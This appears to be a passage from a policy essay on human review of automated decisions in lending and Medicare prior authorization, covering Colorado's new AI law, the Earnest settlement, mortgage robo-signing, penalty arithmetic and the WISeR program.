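Colorado is about to give refused borrowers a right closer to the European one. Its legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a narrower replacement on May 14. It covers decisions made from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law.

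The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers lending and has no general exemption for banks. It applies when a software output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the final choice. A refused borrower can then request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, and must know enough about how the software reached its output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". This standard is more detailed than Article 22's.

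However, the lender has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In the earlier lending example, a review cost the lender $60 and earned it $10 on average. If a lender could refuse any review that loses money, the right would be nearly worthless for small loans. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the state's proposed rules list factors for judging commercial reasonableness and presume in favor of review in some cases. The rules would also require, where feasible, that the reviewer be independent of the original decision-maker and able to work without the software.

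The attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1. A revised draft from October 6 presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the software's output and the decision matched it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a trained reviewer may reach the same answer independently. He argues that the presumption would undermine the incentive to use human reviewers at all.

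The objection has some force, since careful reviewers will usually agree with accurate software. But the presumption doesn't make a refusal unlawful. It only gives the borrower notice and the chance to request review, and the lender can rebut the presumption with evidence that someone independently reviewed substantial information. A more serious problem may be that a lender can also rebut it by showing that it consistently applies a hard cut-off. A lender that refuses everyone with a credit score below 600 might keep many ordinary refusals outside the law's scope this way.

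Crenshaw also says the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This description omits the reviewer's duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software, which are the parts of the statute that forbid signing a file unread.

The law protects insurance customers much less. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on algorithms and unfair discrimination are treated as complying with the new law in their insurance business, and most of the new law doesn't apply to organizations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include health insurers. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from a US privacy group, criticizes the number of exemptions and individuals' inability to sue.

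California also has new rules from January 1. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026) that they generally require a business to offer either an opt-out from automated decisions or an appeal to a person who can overturn them. But the rules apply only if software substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by having someone with real authority to change the result analyze the output. California's privacy law also exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law covers. Colorado's act covers several kinds of data that California's rules exempt (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations*, 2026).

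### One refused loan in four places

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of about $8,000 in January 2027. Her credit report wrongly lists a debt as unpaid, and the lender's software recommends rejecting her application. A clerk glances at the screen for ten seconds and clicks "confirm". The table assumes that the lender uses no sensitive data and that Colorado's law takes effect on schedule.

| Place | Who must look at the application | What the lender must tell her | What she can demand |
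|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A person at the bank, if she asks | That it refused her and used automated processing | An explanation, correction of her data and a review of the decision |
| England | A person at the bank, if she asks, because the clerk's click isn't meaningful | That software made a significant decision about her | Human intervention, a chance to comment and contest the decision, and correction of her data |
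| Texas | Nobody | Its main reasons or her right to request them, and details of any credit report and score it used | A free credit report and an investigation by the credit bureau |
| Colorado | A trained reviewer, if she asks and review is commercially reasonable | The same as in Texas, plus the software's role and how to learn more about it | The same as in Texas, plus human review |

In Germany she can also demand an explanation from the credit agency if the bank relied heavily on its score. In Colorado, the Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the first draft of the rules, lets the lender put the extra information in its federal notice instead of sending a second one. The draft also requires the lender to name each source of her data if she asks. Crenshaw wants lenders to name only categories of sources,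 but a category such as "public records" would not help her much to find out who had reported the debt incorrectly.

The federal notice works fairly well for this kind of mistake. The Texan learns that an unpaid debt counted against her, proves to the credit bureau that she paid it, and applies again. The main drawback is delay, which may matter if she needs the money that month. Colorado's process may not be much faster. *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a letter from the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' group, says the first draft of the rules gives firms ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to resolve it.

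Now suppose the credit report is accurate, but the applicant missed the payments during an illness she has recovered from. In Texas, she learns why the lender refused her, but she has nothing to correct, and the lender can ignore her explanation. In the other three places, she can ask a person to consider her explanation, though the reviewer may still refuse her. Review has the best chance of improving the decision in cases like this, since loan officers at the Chinese lender added most when they recorded information the AI didn't have.

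The applicant's rights also depend on how the clerk handles her file. If he had spent 20 minutes on it and considered approving the loan, the English safeguards would no longer apply, and the German bank could argue that its decision fell outside Article 22. She would keep her right to review under the consumer credit directive, and in Colorado too if the software still influenced the result. Laws that apply only when no person is involved give lenders a reason to add a nominal reviewer. The consumer credit directive and Colorado's act give them much less reason, because a clerk's signature doesn't end the applicant's right to a review.

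Review on request is also much cheaper than reviewing every refusal. If a review costs $60 and five of every 100 refused applicants ask for one, the lender pays $300 instead of $6,000. But the other 95 get no review, and some of them may have had equally good reasons to ask.

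## Enforcing a review rule

A review rule changes what firms do only if the regulator can discover when reviewers sign off on AI decisions without reading the files, and can make that more expensive than reading them. Regulators usually start with the figures firms report routinely, because these cost little to collect. If the figures look odd, regulators read individual files and question the firm and its vendors about the software. Their last step is to issue corrective orders, impose fines and require payments to customers.

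### What the published totals hide

Since March 31, 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to publish yearly figures on prior authorization, including their approval rate and average decision time, according to AIR's *Medicare Advantage Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Policy Options* (2026). KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analyzes the 2025 figures for Medicare Advantage, Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and the federal marketplaces where people buy their own coverage. Insurers refused at least one in eight standard requests, and the rate varied widely from insurer to insurer.

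Totals like these can't show how an insurer treats the few patients who need the most expensive care. In June 2024, the 19 insurers in the inspector general's study received about 22,600 requests for long-term acute care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation and refused about 12,600. Medicare Advantage insurers decide about 4.4 million requests of all kinds in an average month. If the 19 insurers had refused all 22,600, the overall refusal rate would have risen by only about 0.2 percentage points.

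Averages for a whole type of care also hide differences between insurers. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that nursing-facility refusal rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. For rehabilitation, one insurer reversed 14% of the refusals that patients appealed and another reversed 86%.

### The inspector general's request and Medicare's pilot

The HHS inspector general asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal Medicare agency, to collect data on each request, including a standardized type of service and the contractor involved. In June 2026 the office also asked CMS to find out why refusal and overturn rates differ so much, and to fix any breakdowns in the first review of nursing-facility requests. CMS neither accepted nor rejected these recommendations. The inspector general lists the data recommendation as unimplemented, with an update due on December 7, 2026.

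CMS was already preparing the pilot described earlier. In September 2025 it finalized a requirement that all Medicare Advantage plans report individual decisions, but left the starting year blank, according to LeadingAge. In December it decided to begin with volunteers. Mulcahy (2025), in *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals*, told insurers to expect the first submissions in late 2026. The table compares the draft fields for coverage decisions with what an examiner would want to know.

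| Examiner's question | What the insurer would report |
|---|---|
| What did the patient ask for? | A billing code, or a written description if there is no code |
| Did a contractor take part? | Yes or no, without a name |
| Who reviewed an expected medical refusal? | A physician or another health professional, without a name |
| When did the insurer decide? | The date and time at which it had sent all required notices |
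| Did an appeal change the result? | Yes, through a matching case number |
| Did software recommend a refusal? | Nothing |
| Did the reviewer open the file, and for how long? | Nothing |

The pilot therefore meets only part of the recommendation. CMS could see that a contractor took part in a refusal but not whether it was naviHealth. Written descriptions also make it hard to count admissions to a particular kind of facility, since one insurer may write "SNF" and another "subacute rehab".

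The field for the reviewer's qualification may be more useful than it looks. An insurer must fill it in whenever it expected to refuse a request on medical grounds, even if it then approved the request, so CMS could estimate how often clinicians reject a proposed refusal. If an insurer reported 10,000 such reviews and only ten approvals, CMS would have good reason to ask for its computer logs. The decision times would be less helpful, because an insurer that sends its letters overnight would appear to make all its decisions then.

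CMS could also ask insurers how many reviewers they have. In a July 2026 letter to Humana, two senators asked how many employees and contractors had evaluated post-acute requests each year since 2023, and how many of them were doctors (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*). With these figures and the number of requests, CMS could calculate an upper limit on the average review time per case.

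### Reading the files

State insurance regulators inspect claim files in market conduct examinations, which look at how an insurer treats its customers. CMS audits Medicare Advantage insurers in a similar way. Under its audit protocol, examiners collect data from the insurer and compare the insurer's prior authorization practices with requirements in force since January 2024.

Audits have found wrongful refusals but have not ended them. The HHS Office of Inspector General's 2018 report found that CMS had cited 56% of the Medicare Advantage contracts it audited in 2015 for inappropriate refusals. In 2022, the office still described the problems found in annual audits as "widespread and persistent".

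Finding unread files takes a much smaller sample than measuring the error rate. If an insurer's doctors sign one refusal in ten without opening the record, a random sample of 30 refusals has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The examiner can check each refusal against a computer log, without an independent physician. A larger sample would then show how common the practice was, and physicians could examine whether the unread refusals were wrong.

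### Asking about the model and the vendor

Examiners can start from the state insurance commissioners' 2023 model bulletin, under which insurers should expect questions about how they govern, test and document their AI systems, including those they buy. The bulletin also encourages insurers, where appropriate, to include in their vendor contracts audit rights and a duty to cooperate with regulatory inquiries. Without such terms, an insurer may be unable to answer questions about its own refusals because the vendor treats the model as a trade secret.

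The commissioners have since developed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a questionnaire that a dozen states set out to pilot in 2026. Its four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it manages the risks, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data those systems use. Examiners can use the answers to choose which insurers and systems to inspect. But an insurer could answer accurately while its doctors signed refusals without reading them, so the questionnaire can't replace the logs or a test with inserted errors.

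Another weakness of the bulletin as an enforcement tool is that it creates no duty to have a person review a claim. A regulator who finds careless review must therefore show that the review broke some other law, such as a state's ban on refusing claims without a reasonable investigation.

### Massachusetts and Earnest Operations

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its use of software and its employees' decisions. The state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* contains the allegations and the terms. Earnest denied the allegations.

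Earnest's software rejected some applicants before they could submit a full application. Until June 2023, it refused anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, regardless of their ability to repay. The state alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

For people refinancing student loans, the model also used the average default rate at the applicant's college. An applicant with a good income could get a lower score because other former students had defaulted. The state alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. Earnest stopped using the variable in September 2017.

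The state also objected to how Earnest used human judgment. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, ordinary underwriters could override the model on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors but no instructions on how to weigh them. Earnest had no written policy for these overrides and no practice of recording them. An underwriter could offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even when the model's score called for a higher rate. The state alleged that applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different results, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) calls the human assessments "arbitrary".

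According to the allegations, the people and the models also made each other's decisions worse. Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, to replicate past decisions on refinancing, so it could carry the underwriters' inconsistencies into automated lending. When the software gave no specific reason for a refusal, an employee had to supply one without being able to see why the model had refused. Employees chose from a drop-down menu, and when it lacked the real reason, they picked another.

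The settlement requires Earnest to set up an oversight team, test its models and automatic refusal rules for unlawful discrimination every year, and keep a list of every model with its data and test results. Earnest must also stop using college default rates, school rankings and the green card rule. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, the decision and any later default. A regulator could use those records to see whether a difference between groups began with the model or with the underwriters.

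If Earnest uses human judgment in credit decisions, its settlement requires it to train its underwriters in fair lending law, check their decisions annually, control overrides and keep a record of each decision for four years. Earnest can avoid these duties by removing people from the decisions altogether. So although the settlement is a good model for governing human review, it may give a lender a reason to do less of it.

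Earnest has 180 days to assess its compliance, another 90 to correct any problems and 60 more to report, so the state could receive its first report about 11 months after the settlement takes effect. Annual reports follow for three years, and the attorney general can demand the raw data.

Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, points out that Massachusetts relied on consumer protection and fair lending law, so it needed no new AI statute. Metrey reads the complaint about college default rates as being about the failure to test, but the state goes further and treats every use of the variable as a violation. Most of the complaint about underwriters concerns practices that ended in 2018, seven years before the settlement.

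### Robo-signing and the mortgage settlements

Unlike the reviewers in the Earnest case, who had too few rules, employees in the US mortgage scandal known as robo-signing had a clear duty to check each file and didn't do it. A company that wants to foreclose through a court usually proves the debt with a sworn statement from an employee who has checked the loan records. In 2010, lawyers defending homeowners questioned some of these employees under oath. One of them, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which left at most about a minute for each, and that he did not check the figures in them.

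Federal bank regulators then examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and carry out foreclosures. They reported in April 2011 that people often signed without checking the documents. But the borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their loans, and the servicers generally had the papers they needed to foreclose. Examiners found only a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was in bankruptcy.

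The regulators ordered the servicers to correct their procedures and hire independent consultants to look for borrowers harmed by foreclosures in 2009 and 2010. The servicers chose and paid the consultants, subject to the regulators' approval. The work was so slow and expensive that the regulators ended it for most servicers in January 2013, after the consultants had charged nearly $2 billion. Instead, the servicers paid about $3.6 billion to 4.2 million borrowers, in amounts from $300 to $125,000. Most payments depended on broad categories rather than a finding about the individual borrower.

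In February 2012, 49 states and the federal government also reached a $25 billion settlement with the five largest servicers. Much of that sum was relief for borrowers, such as reduced loan balances. The settlement required anyone who signed a sworn statement to have personally reviewed the evidence. A court-appointed monitor regularly tested samples of the servicers' work, which was a real improvement over relying on the signature.

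Practice improved at some banks but not at others. In June 2015, the federal regulator of national banks lifted its orders on three banks and restricted the mortgage business of six others that had not met all the requirements. That March, JPMorgan Chase had admitted filing more than 50,000 notices of changed mortgage payments in bankruptcy courts that the people named as signers had not reviewed. More than 25,000 carried the names of former employees or of staff who had no part in checking them. The rule requiring these notices dates from December 2011, so the bank was filing unreviewed documents well after the 2010 scandal.

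### Comparing penalties with the gain

Robo-signing led to large payments partly because signers had sworn to something false, but a doctor who signs an insurance refusal usually doesn't swear to anything. The Labor Department's settlement over bulk refusals is a closer parallel in health insurance. CMS can fine a Medicare Advantage insurer or stop it from enrolling new members, and states have similar powers. It is uncertain whether CMS or any state has used these powers since 2023 specifically because a required clinical review was nominal.

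The table shows three payments, each divided by the number of cases it covered. The averages are crude because many of the cases involved no wrongdoing and some of the money was not a penalty.

| Case | Payment | Cases covered | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate's claims software, 2010 | $10 million | Nearly 2 million claims | About $5 |
| Mortgage servicers' foreclosures, 2013 | $3.6 billion | 4.2 million borrowers | About $860 |
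| JPMorgan Chase's bankruptcy notices, 2015 | More than $50 million | More than 50,000 notices | About $1,000 |

A $1,000 penalty may be plenty for mortgage paperwork, because not reading it mainly saves the reviewer's time. If a proper check costs $20, the penalty removes the gain as long as the regulator catches at least one unread document in 50.

The same $1,000 penalty would not deter the insurer in the earlier claims example, even if the regulator caught every case, because the insurer gains about $1,268 on each proposed refusal when its doctors sign without reading. If the regulator caught one case in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $12,680 per unread refusal. This creates the same incentive as the break-even penalty of about $11,060 per wrongful refusal, but it applies to each signature. A penalty per unread refusal is easier to impose because the examiner needs only the log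 and doesn't have to prove that the patient qualified for care.

Earnest's payment is harder to judge without knowing how many applicants were affected. In the earlier lending example, an expected penalty of $2,000 for each good applicant wrongly refused made review worthwhile. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the actual penalty would have to be $20,000 per applicant, so $2.5 million would be enough for only 125 of them. But the settlement also imposed years of testing and reporting, which may cost Earnest more than the payment.

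Medicare's star ratings can also work as a penalty, because an insurer with a poor rating loses money and members. CMS plans to drop some of the measures connected with refusals, and AIR warns that this could make insurers less accountable for inappropriate refusals. CMS intends to keep monitoring or displaying some of the dropped measures.

### Private lawsuits as a substitute

Homeowners' lawyers uncovered robo-signing before federal examiners acted, and private plaintiffs still obtain records that regulators don't routinely collect. For example, Medicare's reporting forms don't cover the staff evaluations and discipline records that UnitedHealth must produce in the *Lokken* case. Lawyers who expect a share of any damages have a strong reason to read such records.

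But neither *Lokken* nor the California case against Cigna is likely to reach trial before late 2027, and a patient who needs two more weeks of therapy can't wait that long. Courts also decide only the claims that survive, which may not be the ones that matter most to a regulator. In *Lokken*, the surviving claims concern the promises in UnitedHealth's plan documents, not how many refusals were medically wrong.

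Lawsuits are least useful to people who can't show how a firm reached its decision, like the three patients who lost their claims against Cigna. Borrowers who are refused loans in Colorado can't sue under the state's new AI law, so they will depend on the attorney general. Lawsuits can help regulators decide where to look and can compensate some people afterwards, but they can't provide monthly checks of reviewers' work.

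### WISeR and the regulator's own incentives

CMS also pays for reviews itself, under terms that reward refusals. Since January 2026, its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) program has tested AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, six technology companies review requests for services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as spinal steroid injections and electrical nerve stimulators.

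The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. Companies in the WISeR program instead receive a share of the spending they prevent, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before starting it. The health department had argued that the notice launching the program was only guidance.

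The program has safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and CMS says it regularly audits the companies' decisions. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also ties payment to quality scores, but a low score cuts payment by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the program's records.

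A cut of that size may be too small. Suppose a company earns the same amount on every refusal that stands. It can refuse only the 200 requests that fail Medicare's rules, or also refuse 100 that meet them. If the low score then cuts its pay by 10%, it still earns more by refusing all 300 as long as at least 23 of the 100 wrongful refusals stand. At the appeal and overturn rates for nursing-facility refusals, about 83 would stand. Unlimited resubmission should reduce that number, but how much depends on whether doctors keep resubmitting.

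The early results are mixed. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission, and the share rose to 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures cover the same requests, physicians approved more than half of those that had not passed at first. That makes rubber-stamping unlikely, but it also suggests that many patients would have lost coverage without the physicians.

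Elsewhere, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These services may include a lot of waste, so the numbers don't show how many refusals were wrong. EFF's records also describe long delays. Companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request took 83 days, and doctors in Ohio reported that patients waiting for answers were in severe pain.

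CMS intervened by sending letters to four of the six companies between January and March 2026, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and asked Virtix, in Washington, about "denial patterns that raise questions". It demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer, in Ohio, which had missed an extended deadline for its online portal, and threatened to withhold payment. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter, in Arizona, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

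These letters show that a regulator can act within weeks when a contractor misses a deadline. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that the corrective action against Virtix concerned its timeliness and other operations, not the accuracy of its AI. Careless review is harder to spot than a late letter, which appears in a routine status report. A refusal signed unread but sent on time looks like good performance unless someone checks the log.

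Innovaccer approved every request until its software was ready. This may have cost Medicare money, but it spared patients from refusals that nobody was prepared to review properly. A regulator could require insurers to do the same when their reviewers fall behind, so that a shortage of reviewers costs the insurer money rather than harming patients.

CMS saves money when a WISeR company refuses care, just as an insurer saves money when it refuses care. CMS would therefore have to criticize its own payment method to argue that such savings distort review. This doesn't prove that CMS will go easy on insurers, and the agency has a legitimate interest in stopping fraud, but an independent body such as the inspector general is better placed to test WISeR's reviewers. It could insert known errors into each company's queue and publish the share that reviewers catch beside the company's refusal rate.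 WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031 unless Congress ends it sooner.
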